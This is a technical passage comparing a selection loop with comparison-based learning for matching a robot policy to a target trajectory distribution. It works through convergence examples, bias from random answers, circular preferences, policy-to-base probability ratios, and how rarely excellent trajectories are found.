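Only the last method is guaranteed to converge to a chosen distribution when the answers are random. Comparisons make this possible by letting the learner correct itself. Suppose two trajectories have costs 0 and 1 and start out equally common. A selection loop with infinite $K$ produces the better one 73%, 88% and 95% of the time after one, two and three rounds. In comparisons, the better trajectory wins 73% of the time in every round. With $\gamma = 1$ and an even base distribution, a learner that fits these comparisons keeps producing it 73% of the time, and would come back down towards that rate if it started at 95%.

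Recovering the true cost from comparisons depends on the choice rule being right. If one answer in ten is random and the learner does not allow for it, true cost gaps of 1 and 3 are estimated as 0.89 and 2.28, even with unlimited data. The selection loop would still lower the expected cost every round, because its guarantee requires only that better trajectories have larger weights. Circular preferences also affect the two methods differently. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A equally often, and each pair is compared equally often, the likelihood fit gives all three the same cost, which does not reflect the strong preferences behind the answers.

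The learner also needs to calculate the ratio between the probabilities that its policy and the base model assign to each trajectory. For a robot, it can do this without a model of the environment, because the state-transition probabilities are the same for both and cancel. But if the environment is random, there may be no policy that produces the target distribution over trajectories, because a policy can't control the random outcomes of its actions, such as whether a gamble wins.

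Even with resampling, rare behaviour is hard to find the first time. If the robot produces an excellent trajectory once in a million runs, and nothing else in the data points towards it, the user must judge about 500,000 random pairs before she can expect to see it once.
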